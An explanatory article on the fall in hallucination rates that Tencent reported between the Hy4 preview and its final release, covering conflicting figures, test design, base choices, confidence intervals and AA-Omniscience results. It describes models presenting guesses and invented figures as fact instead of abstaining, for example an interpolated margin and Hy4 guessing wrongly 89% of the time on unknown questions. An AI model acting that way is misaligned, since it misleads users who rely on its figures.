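# Hy4's hallucination rate: the fall Tencent reported between the preview and the final release

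## Hy4, its preview and what hallucination means

On 4 November 2026 the Chinese technology company Tencent released the final version of its large language model Hy4. Tencent reported that this version hallucinates, or presents false and unsupported statements as fact, far less often than the preview of 28 August. Tencent's English press release gives a fall in the hallucination rate from 12.95% to 7.2%, but 凤凰网's *腾讯Hy4正式版来了* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Phoenix, gives a fall from 15.76% to 5.45%.

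### The model

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Hy4 has 770 billion parameters but uses only about 49 billion for any one token, because it has a mixture-of-experts design. Tencent's model card for the preview describes 78 layers, all but the first of which contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, plus one more that every token passes through. Each of these layers sends a token to the eight of its 256 experts that score highest for it. Running Hy4 therefore requires enough memory for all 770 billion parameters, but the computation for each token uses only about 6% of them.

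The Hy4 preview is much larger than Hy3, the model Tencent finished in July. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *Introducing Hy4 Preview*. Hy3 took up 598 gigabytes and had 295 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active.

Hy4's context window is about a million tokens, compared with 256,000 for Hy3. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, including the user's request, any documents or search results, and whatever the model has already written during the task. A million tokens is very roughly 700,000 English words, enough for several years of a company's annual reports.

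Hy4 also has open weights, meaning that Tencent publishes the model's parameters and anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify it. The weights came out after the final version's launch. Tencent promised them "in the coming days" on 4 November and published them on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026), under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The preview's weights had come out under the same licence on its launch day. Outsiders can now put the same questions to both versions and count the false answers, but they would have to write their own questions because the rates Tencent reported come from an internal test.

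### A preview first, then a final version

The final version of Hy4 came out 68 days after the preview, a deliberate gap that gave users time to respond. According to IT168's *腾讯混元 Hy4 preview发布，稳居开源模型第一梯队* (2026), Tencent rebuilt the infrastructure behind its models in February 2026 and has since released a major version about every two months, each time with a preview first and a final version after user feedback. To collect feedback on Hy4, the company made the preview free for two weeks in WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy, its products for office work and programming. Tencent writes in the preview's model card that it "would rather ship early and hear what breaks".

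According to the card, Tencent already knew that the preview spent longer than necessary reasoning through complex tasks and tended to check its own work too much. The card doesn't list hallucination as a known problem, and Tencent's launch announcement for the preview gives no hallucination rate. Tencent reported the preview's rate in November, in a comparison with the final release. It is unclear how much of the later fall was due to users' complaints.

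Hy3 went through the same cycle. Its preview came out in late April and its final version on 6 July, when Tencent reported a fall in the hallucination rate from 12.5% to 5.4%, a figure recorded in 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy3正式发布* (2026). There is no good reason to assume that the Hy3 and Hy4 tests were alike. The Hy3 figure is listed under product experience, the Hy4 figure comes from a search test, and Tencent may have changed the questions, the graders or both. If the tests were alike, the rate rose back above 12% with the Hy4 preview and then fell to about the final Hy3 level or slightly higher, depending on which of the two Hy4 figures is correct. In both cases, Tencent compared the final release with a preview it had described as unfinished, which is easier to beat than the last finished model.

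### What changed in between

The final version has the same 770 billion parameters as the preview, so the differences lie in training and in what the model can do. Dotson (2026) reports in *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model* that Tencent enlarged both stages of training.

Pre-training comes first and uses the most text. The model learns to predict each next token across an enormous quantity of it, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. The result is a base model, which continues a text plausibly but isn't specifically trained to answer questions. Given a question, it may well continue with three more, because many web pages do. Post-training covers all later training, including training on examples of good answers, on tool use, and on tasks where the training program rewards some results and penalises others. It shapes how the model answers,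 when it runs a search, and whether it says so when it has no answer. Hy4 can be compared before and after post-training because Tencent published the base model alongside the finished one on 20 November, as 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4正式开源，覆盖四大开源社区* (2026) notes. The preview's model card lists no base model.

The final Hy4 adds two abilities. It handles images and video, whereas the preview accepted only text, and it can operate a computer, either by typing commands or by using the windows and buttons a person would use. 杨 (2026), in *腾讯混元 Hy4 正式版发布*, mentions special training on professional software such as Blender, a 3D modelling program, and on long tasks across several applications. Tencent also tuned how the model searches for and checks information, and its press release gives the hallucination figures directly after describing that work.

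Hy4 is a strong open model, some distance behind the best one. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, *Hy3の知能、性能、料金の分析*). Hy4 scores 35 on the index, which puts Tencent second among Chinese laboratories, behind Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46. These scores come from a column of 12 November, *腾讯混元Hy4去同福客栈打工，干得怎么样？* (数智奔流, 2026). The column also reports that Hy4 costs about $0.78 per task on the index and that Grok 4.7, with the same score, costs about ten times as much.

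### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false statement, or one unsupported by the evidence available to the model, that the model presents as fact. That evidence is everything the model has when it answers, including the user's message, attached files, search results and tool outputs. Hallucinations can arise in quite different ways, as examples from an imaginary freight company, Harrow & Pell, will show.

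Suppose a user asks, with search switched off, when Harrow & Pell went public. The model answers 2011, but the right year is 2014. It had no document to draw on, so it produced the year from its parameters, and it stated the wrong year as confidently as it would have stated the right one. The user can catch the mistake only by checking another source.

With search switched on, the model might find the company's annual report, which correctly says that revenue grew by 4%, but write that profit grew by 4% and link to the report. This kind of false fact is more misleading, because the link makes the sentence look checked and a busy reader may not open it.

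Finally, the user wants a table of operating margins for the past five years, but the search finds reports for only four. The model fills the empty cell with 6.8%, about halfway between the neighbouring years, and does not mark it as an estimate. Even if the figure is right, it is a hallucination, because the model had no evidence for it and presented it as fact. Writing "report not found" in the cell, or adding a note that 6.8% was an interpolation, would have been acceptable.

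Tencent's second figure covers this last kind of gap. The press release describes "errors caused by unsupported assumptions" and the Chinese report describes errors that come from guessing. Both give a fall in the rate from 23.1% to 5.6%. An unsupported-assumption error, then, is one the model makes by guessing where it lacks evidence. The word "errors" suggests that a correct guess would not count, but this is unclear.

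No single remedy works for all of these errors. Search can supply the year Harrow & Pell went public. It doesn't help with the profit figure, because the model already had the right page, and it can't supply the missing margin if nobody ever put the report online. In that last case, the honest course is to abstain, which means saying "I don't know", or that part of the task is unfinished, instead of guessing. A model can get much better at avoiding one kind of error while staying poor at avoiding another, and a single hallucination rate doesn't show these differences.

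A hallucination rate can also depend heavily on its base, the number that the count of hallucinations is divided by. If ten answers contain ten claims each, and four of the answers contain six false claims between them, the rate is 6% per claim and 40% per answer. Both figures are correct, so a percentage can't be compared with another unless the base of each is known.

### Why it matters for WorkBuddy

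Tencent built Hy4 largely for use as an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and its own earlier output. If asked to compare three companies, a chatbot writes a reply, while an agent looks up the companies' reports, copies figures into a spreadsheet, calculates ratios and writes slides. Each step builds on earlier ones, so a number the agent invents early on ends up in the spreadsheet, where it looks the same as the real figures.

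WorkBuddy is Tencent's agent product for office work, and it uses Hy4. Users can edit Word, Excel and PowerPoint files together with the model. WorkBuddy can also draw on chats, emails, calendars, documents and meetings through WeCom, Tencent's messaging service for companies. According to the press release, Hy4 can track the history of several projects at once, pick out unfinished tasks and warn of deadlines. People who use such a tool to avoid reading everything themselves are unlikely to notice a made-up deadline, so the error can do damage.

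Hallucinations can do even more harm in finance, because an analyst's report consists mostly of figures and claims about their sources, and a single invented margin can change a recommendation to buy or sell. Tencent trained Hy4 on tens of thousands of tasks modelled on fund research, securities analysis and quantitative investment. It also had 213 finance professionals, 153 of them from outside institutions, judge models blind on 579 real tasks. Hy4 came first among the open models with 3.04 points, just ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 with 2.97. It makes sense that Tencent reported its hallucination figures next to this test, in the finance part of the press release, and described the work on search as a way to make the model more useful in "financial and other workplace scenarios".

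In an early trial of Hy4 in WorkBuddy, a Chinese financial newspaper had it download the reports of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu since 2020 and compare the companies from the viewpoints of an industry researcher, a buy-side analyst, an investment manager and a risk analyst. The tester likened the result to an intern's first draft, according to the column 数智奔流. In its own WorkBuddy trial, the column gave Hy4 a crowded picture of an old inn and asked for a numbered inventory of the small objects in it, with anything blurred or half hidden marked as uncertain. Hy4 drew 67 numbered boxes on the picture and compiled a table of 15 kinds of object. Much of the result was good. Hy4 found, for example, a die on the edge of a table and a key ring on a stair post. But box 52 surrounded a copper bell and box 53 a vine, while the table listed number 53 as a bell and number 52 as a hanging ornament. The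 error arose in the move from picture to table, and the reviewers found it by checking the numbers themselves.

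## The figures Tencent reported, in two versions

Both sets of hallucination figures come from Tencent and date from launch day. 凤凰网 reported the larger fall at 13:27 Beijing time on 4 November and said it was measured on a search test that Tencent had built. In its English press release, Tencent attributed the smaller fall only to "internal evaluations". The table calls the pair in 凤凰网 the "Chinese figures" and the pair in the press release the "English figures".

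| | Hy4 preview | Final Hy4 | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Chinese figures | 15.76% | 5.45% | 10.31 | 65% |
| Hallucination rate, English figures | 12.95% | 7.2% | 5.75 | 44% |
| Unsupported-assumption errors, same in both | 23.1% | 5.6% | 17.5 | 76% |

The fall in points is a subtraction, such as 15.76 minus 5.45. The relative fall is that difference divided by the starting rate, which gives the share of the preview's errors that disappeared.

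Rounding can't explain the difference between the two sets of figures. By the Chinese figures, the preview hallucinated on about 158 of every 1,000 occasions when it could have, and final Hy4 on about 55, leaving aside whether an occasion is a whole answer or a single claim. The English figures are 130 and 72. Final Hy4 therefore hallucinates about a third more often by the English figures than by the Chinese ones, and its rate fell by little more than half as many percentage points.

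The figures for unsupported assumptions are hard to reconcile with either set of hallucination rates. If these errors are a kind of hallucination, they can't be more common than hallucinations as a whole, yet the preview's 23.1% is higher than both of its hallucination rates. Tencent probably divided the two counts by different totals or took them from different tests.

### Where each set appeared

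Tencent published its English page at 08:06 UTC (16:06 in Beijing), more than two and a half hours after the report in 凤凰网. It changed the page at 13:45 UTC, but the time stamp doesn't show whether the change affected the figures.

The press release also went out through WebWire, a distribution service, and that copy contains the 12.95% and 7.2% figures. A picture in it is time-stamped 10:48:35, with no time zone. If that time is in UTC, the copy was made before Tencent's edit, so the English text already had the figures. If it is in US Eastern time, the copy was made about two hours after the edit, and the figures could have been part of that edit.

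Some outlets printed neither set of figures. Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology outlet, had early access to the model and drew on Tencent's launch blog, but its launch report, which 凤凰网 carried at 14:30 Beijing time, gave no hallucination rate. Instead, it described one case in which the tester asked Hy4 for slides on SpaceX's third-quarter results. A regional block stopped the model from downloading one of the files, so it searched for the information elsewhere and mentioned the restriction in its answer. The tester checked several figures in the slides and found them correct.

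The news site DoNews also left the rate out of its launch report, which 杨 wrote that afternoon. The site published a rate on 24 November, when Hy4 joined the library of Ollama, a platform for running language models. In *腾讯旗舰 Hy4 登陆 Ollama 平台*, 杨 (2026) cited internal Tencent data for a fall from 15.8% to 5.5%, which are the Chinese figures, rounded. The article adds an official caution that Hy4 can still make mistakes on very complex factual tasks.

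Press coverage also repeated the English figures. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber ran the headline *Tencent, yapay zekada halüsinasyon oranını yüzde 7,2'ye indirdi* ("Tencent has cut the AI hallucination rate to 7.2%"). Readers in Turkey and China could therefore come away with different rates for the same model, both traceable to Tencent.

News coverage tends to omit the description of the test. DonanımHaber's headline mentions no test. The summary of the 凤凰网 article gives the 5.45% right after the finance test score, so a hurried reader would take it for a result from finance professionals. The article itself separates the two results.

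### Why the two sets might differ

None of these reports describes either set of figures as a correction of the other, but Tencent may have revised them. The English page appeared after the first Chinese reports, so Tencent had time to find a problem with its figures and put better ones in the English text. However, the English text could also contain the older figures, because translators work from drafts and may have used numbers that the Chinese side had already replaced. The DoNews article is also evidence against a revision. If Tencent had withdrawn 15.76% and 5.45% on 4 November, they would probably not have reappeared almost three weeks later as the company's internal data, unless 杨 took them from an old report.

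Two separate tests, or two runs of one test, would fit the numbers better. The preview's rate is 2.81 points lower in the English figures than in the Chinese ones, while the final model's rate is 1.75 points higher. A change in the difficulty of the questions or the strictness of the grader would normally move both rates in the same direction. They would move in opposite directions only if the mix of questions changed, perhaps to include fewer of the kind that Tencent's work on search had targeted, or by chance.

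Chance matters most in a small test, and the Chinese figures suggest that this one may have been small. If Tencent put the same number of questions to both models and counted the answers that contained a hallucination, the smallest number of questions that can produce 15.76% is 165, with 26 bad answers. Nine bad answers out of 165 make 5.45%, the other figure. Only about one in 60 percentages with two decimal places would match a whole number of answers out of 165.

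The English figures fit a test of 139 questions, with 18 bad answers from the preview and ten from final Hy4. That match is much weaker than the Chinese one, because 7.2% has only one decimal place and is easier to match by chance. Neither match proves how many questions the test had. A multiple of 165 questions would give the same Chinese percentages, and a test with many thousands of questions can produce almost any percentage. The calculation also fails if Tencent counted claims instead of answers, since two models rarely make the same number of claims.

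Still, if the test was about that size, the disagreement looks much less strange. On 165 questions, a rate of 15.76% has a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of nearly three points, and a rate of 5.45% has one of nearly two. The two sets of figures differ by about that much at each end. Tencent could have tested the same two models on two samples of questions from the same pool and obtained both sets without any mistake. The fall in the English figures would then be fairly uncertain, because chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 18 against ten roughly one time in ten.

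The unsupported-assumption figures are identical in both texts, but that doesn't rule out a second test. If these figures have their own base or come from their own test, Tencent could have repeated the other measurement without repeating this one.

"Preview" may also refer to two different models. According to IT Home's *腾讯混元：Hy4 preview 模型升级* (2026), Tencent deployed an updated Hy4 preview on 7 September, ten days after the launch, to deal with the first build's long thinking and excessive self-checking. The August and September builds may well hallucinate at different rates, and Tencent could have used one for the Chinese figures and the other for the English ones. That would explain the two starting figures, but not the two final ones.

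The difference could also be a mistake. The two texts share the second pair of figures and the finance score, so they clearly draw on the same material. But an ordinary typo would not turn 15.76 into 12.95 and 5.45 into 7.2. Someone would have had to copy the wrong row of a table, and that row might still hold real results from another test. The English release gives one figure to two decimal places (12.95%) and the other to one (7.2%), which slightly suggests careless handling, although the second could be 7.20% without its last zero.

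The quickest check would be to read the Chinese press release, which Tencent's English page links to in simplified and traditional versions. If those versions give 15.76% and 5.45%, Tencent published different figures in translations of the same announcement, and a copying mistake becomes more likely. If they give 12.95% and 7.2%, the press release is consistent across languages and the other pair came from a different document, perhaps the launch blog.

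The system card, the safety document that Tencent published with the weights on 20 November, is less likely to help. 凤凰网 lists its contents as Tencent's methods for evaluating safety, the results and the known risks, and mentions no hallucination rate. For now, it is safest to say that Tencent reported a relative fall of either 44% or 65%.

### The same kind of fall in July

In July, Tencent reported a fall of similar size for Hy3, from 12.5% to 5.4%, a drop of 7.1 points or 57%. Common-sense errors, a category 凤凰网 doesn't define in its report, fell by half, from 25.4% to 12.7%. In the same report, 凤凰网 said the share of tasks solved in WorkBuddy and other products had risen from 72% to 90%.

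At face value, Hy4 preview hallucinated 2.4 to 2.9 times as often as final Hy3. Final Hy4 hallucinated as often as Hy3 by the Chinese figures and a third more often by the English figures, despite having 2.6 times as many parameters.

The preview could really have been less reliable, because it was a new model rather than Hy3 with more training. Huxiu's *Hy4，很好，很腾讯* (2026), a column on a Chinese business site, explains that Tencent dropped Hy3's architecture and rebuilt the model on published designs from two other Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek and Zhipu. The changes included a new attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it. If post-training had made Hy3 more careful, Tencent would have had to repeat much of that work on the new model.

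The column also argues that Tencent focused its post-training on tool use and office work. The preview's scores rose steeply on agent and engineering tests, but much less on tests of mathematics and difficult knowledge questions. A model trained this way might well get better at finishing tasks without getting better at noticing that it lacks a fact.

Hy4 preview was a capable model in general. Tencent's model card for the preview describes a blind test in which 163 of the company's own experts rated answers to 203 engineering tasks. Hy4 preview scored 2.99 on average, slightly ahead of Zhipu's GLM 5.3 at 2.92. This result is compatible with a higher hallucination rate, because a program that runs can earn a high rating even if the same model invents dates when someone asks about a company's history.

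The other explanation, which has more evidence, is that Tencent changed the test. It moved from product experience to a search test. The second category also changed, from common-sense errors in July to errors from guessing in November, which suggests a new way of sorting mistakes and perhaps new questions. Tencent would also have had a good reason to write harder questions, because once a model gets down to 5.4%, the old test leaves little room to show further progress.

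If the November test was harder, final Hy4 may be considerably more reliable than Hy3 even though their rates are almost the same. The published figures aren't enough to tell. An outside test that included both versions of Hy3, whose weights are also public, could show whether Hy4 preview really was less reliable than Hy3.

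## How the rate was measured, and what is not disclosed

Neither 凤凰网's launch report nor Tencent's English press release explains how the company measured Hy4's hallucination rates. Still, any search test involves much the same steps, and the tester's choice at each one can move the final percentage by several points.

### From a question to a percentage

The tester first chooses the questions. The University of Hong Kong's business school has published the design of its own hallucination test. One of the test's three kinds of factual question requires the model to look up information itself, for instance about a person, a historical event or a work of literature. The sample questions come with reference answers and examples of hallucinated ones, and the school checks whether the model's answers are outdated or invented.

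The school based its questions partly on mistakes that language models commonly make. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it probably produces a higher rate than an ordinary user would see. Almost any current model would have a hallucination rate near zero on questions about capital cities, but the rate might be higher on questions about the accounts of small freight companies.

Suppose one question is about how Harrow & Pell, the imaginary freight company, did last year. The model now has to search, and the tester must decide whether it searches the live web or a stored collection of pages. The live web is closer to real use, but it changes. If Tencent tested the preview in August and final Hy4 in November, the later model may have found pages that did not exist in August. The search tool matters too, because a poor one may miss the annual report, and the model would then have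 to guess or abstain.

Suppose the model then writes in its answer that Harrow & Pell had revenue of £212 million, up 4%, moved 1.3 million pallets, opened a depot in Leeds and closed one in Hull. It adds that the company employed 1,900 people, bought 60 electric lorries, paid a dividend of 11p, replaced its finance director and had an operating margin of 6.8%. The pages the model found support everything except the margin, which doesn't appear in them. The model guessed it, and the real figure is 5.9%.

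Next, a grader splits the answer into claims that can each be true or false. This answer contains ten, but another grader might treat "revenue of £212 million, up 4%" as a single claim and count nine. The false claim about the margin would then be 11% of the claims instead of 10%.

The grader checks each claim against a source, which can be a reference answer, the pages the model retrieved, or anything else the grader can find. The choice of source sometimes changes the verdict. If the guessed margin had been right, a grader using a reference answer would have passed it, while one using only the retrieved pages would have marked it as unsupported. If the model had repeated a wrong number of lorries from a retrieved page, a grader using only those pages would have passed the false claim.

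A person or another language model may make these decisions. People are slow and expensive, so a large test usually needs a model for at least part of the work. Both make mistakes, and the tester can measure how many by having specialists regrade a sample of the answers without seeing the first verdict.

The judge's mistakes can make the reported fall smaller or larger than the real one. Suppose the judge catches 90% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 3% of good ones. If the preview really hallucinated in 14.7% of its answers and final Hy4 in 2.9%, the judge would report about 15.8% and 5.5%, almost exactly the Chinese figures. The real fall would be 80%, but the reported fall would be only 65%, because more than half of the answers flagged for final Hy4 would be false alarms. If the newer model's hallucinated answers are better written and include more links, the judge may miss more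 of them, which would make the reported fall too large.

### What the rate is a percentage of

In the last step, the tester counts the hallucinations and divides by a base. The answer about Harrow & Pell contains one false claim, and its hallucination rate varies greatly depending on the base.

| Base | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1 of 1 contains a hallucination | 100% |
| Claims | 1 of 10 is a hallucination | 10% |
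| Errors | 1 of 1 came from guessing | 100% |

The last row breaks down the errors, so it can't show how often the model goes wrong. Suppose a second answer also has ten claims and one error, but the error came from misreading a page. The first two results stay at 100% and 10%, while the share of errors that came from guessing drops to 50%.

If the hallucination rate is the share of answers that contain at least one false claim, it depends heavily on answer length. If 1.7% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, about 15.8% of its ten-claim answers will contain a false claim, compared with 8.2% of its five-claim answers. A model could therefore nearly halve its rate by making half as many claims per answer, even if the same share of its claims were false.

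The tester must also decide how to count abstentions. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, abstains on 20 and hallucinates on eight. Its rate is 8% of all questions, or 10% of the questions it tried to answer. If a later version abstains on 50 and hallucinates on four, the rate halves to 4% of all questions but falls only to 8% of attempted ones. A model that always abstains would have a perfect score when the rate is measured over all questions, so testers need to report the share of correct answers alongside the hallucination rate. Tencent's press release gives no such share for the internal search test.

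Tencent's later results in mathematics show how much the choice of which attempts to count can matter for Hy4. In December the company tested the model on 140 open problems. Of the solutions Hy4 claimed, 9.5% were wrong, which 凤凰网 reported as its hallucination rate, compared with 14.6% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 19.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate excludes attempts in which Hy4 reported failure. These were the large majority, since the model solved a problem on a single attempt only 26.4% of the time, and 95.7% of its failed attempts were reported as unfinished proofs. Wrong claims made up about 3% of all attempts.

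The same behaviour therefore gives a hallucination rate of 9.5% or about 3%. The 5.45% from the search test could be either kind of figure, so comparing it with the 9.5% doesn't show that Hy4 is more truthful about companies than about geometry.

### What Tencent disclosed

The table lists the details that Tencent's press release and the launch reports give about the internal search test, and how each could affect the result.

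| Detail | Disclosed at launch | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who built the test | Tencent | The company chose what to measure |
| Use of search | Yes | The rate may not hold when search is off |
| Models compared | Hy4 preview and final Hy4 | There were two builds of the preview |
| Number of questions | No | Chance has more influence on a small test |
| Topics | No | Obscure or very recent topics are harder |
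| Search tool | No | A poor tool leaves more gaps to fill |
| Reasoning setting | No | Longer reasoning gives more room for checking |
| Judge | No | Missed errors and false alarms change the rate |
| Base | No | Rates per claim are usually far lower than rates per answer |
| Abstentions | No | Including them in the base lowers the rate |

Tencent described its finance test much more fully. It disclosed the number of tasks and judges, that about 70% of the professionals had more than five years' experience, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both scored 2.68. These details give readers some basis for interpreting Hy4's score of 3.04. Tencent gave no such detail for the hallucination figures, which appear a few paragraphs later in the same press release.

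The model card for the final version may give more detail. The system card, which TechNode calls a "safety evaluation card", is less likely to.

According to IntuitionLabs' *Tencent Hy4 Preview* (2026), a review of the August model, the preview reasons at length by default, on a setting called "high", unless a developer switches this off. If Tencent ran the two versions on different reasoning settings, part of the fall in the hallucination rate could come from the extra reasoning. The recommended temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, is 0.9. At that level the same model can answer a question correctly on one run and invent something on the next, so a careful tester would run each question several times and average the results.

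The review also quotes Tencent as saying that Hy4 preview helped with "the automated optimization of training methods, data strategies, evaluation frameworks". Tencent has not said that a Hy model wrote or graded the search test. If one did grade it, it might have marked false claims as correct because it would have made the same claims itself.

### Why 23.1% can be larger than 15.76%

Tencent's second figure, the preview's 23.1% for unsupported-assumption errors, is higher than the 15.76% hallucination rate. If all of these errors are hallucinations, the two figures must have different bases. Otherwise, Tencent must have counted some guesses as errors but not as hallucinations. The July figures for Hy3 look similar, with a common-sense error rate about twice the hallucination rate, so this may be how Tencent usually presents its results.

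One possible base is the set of questions for which the search finds no answer, because only on those does the model have to choose between guessing and abstaining. A preview that guessed wrongly on 23.1% of those questions and did better on the rest could have an overall rate of 15.76%. The second figure may instead come from a separate test, perhaps one made up of whole office tasks.

The simplest explanation is that the second figure is a share of the hallucinations. On this reading, guessing caused 23.1% of the preview's hallucinations and 5.6% of final Hy4's. The English press release's phrase "errors caused by unsupported assumptions" is compatible with this, and the arithmetic supports it well.

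The Chinese hallucination rates fit a test of 165 or 330 questions, and no other size below 495. If Tencent asked 330 questions, the preview hallucinated on 52 and final Hy4 on 18. Twelve out of 52 is 23.1% and one out of 18 is 5.6%, so all four published figures match exactly.

| | Hy4 preview | Final Hy4 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 330 | 330 |
| Answers with a hallucination | 52 (15.76%) | 18 (5.45%) |
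| Of these, caused by guessing | 12 (23.1% of 52) | 1 (5.6% of 18) |
| Of these, with another cause | 40 | 17 |

This is an inference from the percentages, and Tencent has published no such counts. The match could be a coincidence, but that is not very likely. Only about one in a thousand pairs of percentages with one decimal place could come from 52 and 18 answers in this way. A chance match is more likely than that suggests, because there are several ways to combine the four figures and one of them might have worked by luck. No whole number of answers out of 165 or 330 gives 23.1%, so that figure can't be a share of all the questions in a test of either size.

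The rival explanations also fit the figures, but these matches are weaker evidence. If 108 of 165 questions had no findable answer, 25 wrong guesses by the preview and six by final Hy4 would give the right percentages. But some group size is likely to fit when any number up to 165 is allowed. The English figures fit a test of 502 questions in which the preview hallucinated on 65, including 15 guesses, and final Hy4 on 36, including two guesses. This match is also weaker evidence, because many more test sizes are compatible with 12.95% and 7.2%.

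If the count of 330 is right, the second figure has been widely misread. Guessing errors would have fallen by 92%, from 12 to one, rather than by the 76% that Tencent's percentages suggest. But guessing would have caused fewer than a quarter of the preview's hallucinations. Of the 34 hallucinations that disappeared, 11 would have been guesses and 23 would have had other causes, such as a misread page or an outdated source. Most of the progress would therefore have been in reading and checking sources rather than in avoiding guesses.

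The 5.6% would also depend on a single answer. If two of the 18 hallucinations had been wrong guesses instead of one, it would have been 11.1%. Even if guessing caused the same share of both models' hallucinations, final Hy4 would still have had one guess or none about 9% of the time. The fall in the number of guesses, from 12 to one, is much harder to explain by chance.

### How much of the fall could be chance

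The same counts make it possible to estimate how precise the hallucination rates are. A test uses a sample of the questions people might ask, and another sample would have given a somewhat different rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range for the rate the model would have on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Intervals calculated this way contain that rate in about 95 of 100 such tests.

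The table uses the Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works well for small samples and low rates. The table assumes that the answer to each question counts as either hallucinated or not, and that both models were given the same number of questions.

| Size of test | Hy4 preview | Final Hy4 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 questions (26 and 9 failures) | 11.0% to 22.1% | 2.9% to 10.0% | 3.7 to 17.1 |
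| 330 questions (52 and 18 failures) | 12.2% to 20.1% | 3.5% to 8.5% | 5.7 to 15.1 |

Even in the smaller test, the two models' intervals don't overlap. If the versions were equally prone to hallucinate, a gap of 26 against nine would arise only a few times in a thousand, and far less often with 330 questions. The Chinese figures therefore make it reasonable to believe that final Hy4 really did better than the preview on the kind of questions Tencent asked.

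The size of the improvement is less clear. With 165 questions, the relative fall could be anywhere from 28% to 83%, and with 330, it could be from 42% to 79%. Both ranges include the 44% fall in Tencent's English figures. Publishing the rates to two decimal places suggests more precision than a test of this size can support, since one answer in 165 changes the rate by 0.6 percentage points.

If Tencent used a much larger test, the intervals would be narrow. But another result in the press release may also come from a small test. Tencent reports a pass rate of 96.15% for Hy4 in its evaluation of WorkBuddy, and the smallest test that could give that rate is one with 26 tasks, 25 of them passed.

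The intervals may be too wide or too narrow, depending on the test's design. If both models answered the same questions, which is the natural way to compare them, the fall is probably more certain than the table suggests, because much of the effect of drawing hard or easy questions is the same for both. The fall is less certain if the test contained several questions about the same company, since one missing annual report could cause five failures at once, and those five would provide little more evidence than one. The same problem arises if Tencent counted individual claims, because the claims in one answer often rely on the same page.

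Confidence intervals account only for random sampling error, not for errors by the judge, changes in the web between August and November, or any training aimed at questions like those in the test. A larger test would not remove these problems, but it would estimate the fall more precisely by Tencent's own method. The company would need roughly 2,000 questions to measure a rate of about 5.5% to within one percentage point either way.

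## What other tests of Hy4 show

Hy4's hallucination rate depends heavily on the task. On AA-Omniscience, an Artificial Analysis test in which models answer factual questions from memory, Hy4 guesses wrongly 89% of the time when it doesn't know the answer, according to the November column by 数智奔流. In a test Tencent ran in December on open mathematics problems, it acknowledged almost every failure. Both results are compatible with the 5.45% or 7.2% from Tencent's internal search test.

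### A test without search

The original AA-Omniscience was a closed-book test, in which a model must answer from memory. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) explains that an AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded those that were too easy or ambiguous. Each question had a short, exact answer, such as a date, a name or a number.

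The model gets no documents or tools. It is told to give only the answer, but also that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Hy4 therefore guessed even though it had been invited to abstain.

Another language model then sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the requested detail, and "28.0" is incorrect. An answer such as "I'm not certain" counts as an abstention. The hallucination rate is

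hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

where *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones and *a* the number of abstentions. Correct answers don't appear in the formula at all. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions right and 20 partly right, answers 534 wrongly and abstains on 46. Its hallucination rate is 534 out of 600, or 89%, although it was wrong on only 53% of all the questions.

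Describing the rate as covering questions a model "doesn't know" is therefore slightly inaccurate. A lucky guess counts as a correct answer and is left out of the rate's denominator. A wrong date that the model learned in training counts as a hallucination, even if nothing in the model marked the date as doubtful. The grading is also strict enough in places that some of Hy4's errors may be near misses rather than inventions. For example, the grader's instructions treat "1.5" as incorrect when a software version's full number is 1.5.0. However, the grader counts an answer as an abstention if it admits ignorance and then offers two possible names, so Hy4 could have shared its best guess without penalty by saying that it was unsure.

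All the original questions were in English, and many of the sources came from English-speaking countries. This may put a Chinese model at a disadvantage, mainly by lowering the number of questions it gets right, but it doesn't explain why the model so rarely abstains on the rest.

Chance affects this result much less than the result of Tencent's search test, which may have had only 165 or 330 questions. If Hy4 failed to answer 2,000 questions correctly, the margin of error on the 89% would be about 1.4 percentage points.

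### Hy4 and its rivals

Some models have far lower rates. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 share the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. Judging by its name, LFM3-1.7B has only 1.7 billion parameters, so it can't hold much knowledge. A low rate shows that a model tends to abstain instead of answering wrongly, not that it has broad knowledge.

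For this reason, Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest, at 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly. That is a little over half of the 21% it didn't get right, which is its hallucination rate. It leads on net score because it usually knows the answer, even though it often guesses when it doesn't.

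With a hallucination rate of 89%, Hy4's overall results could likewise vary widely, depending on how many questions it gets right. 数智奔流 doesn't give that number, so the table shows the results for three possible values.

| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62.3% | −32.3 |
| 50% | 44.5% | +5.5 |
| 70% | 26.7% | +43.3 |

Hy4 would have to answer about 47% of the questions correctly to reach a net score of zero, while a model with a rate of 4% would need to answer about 4% correctly.

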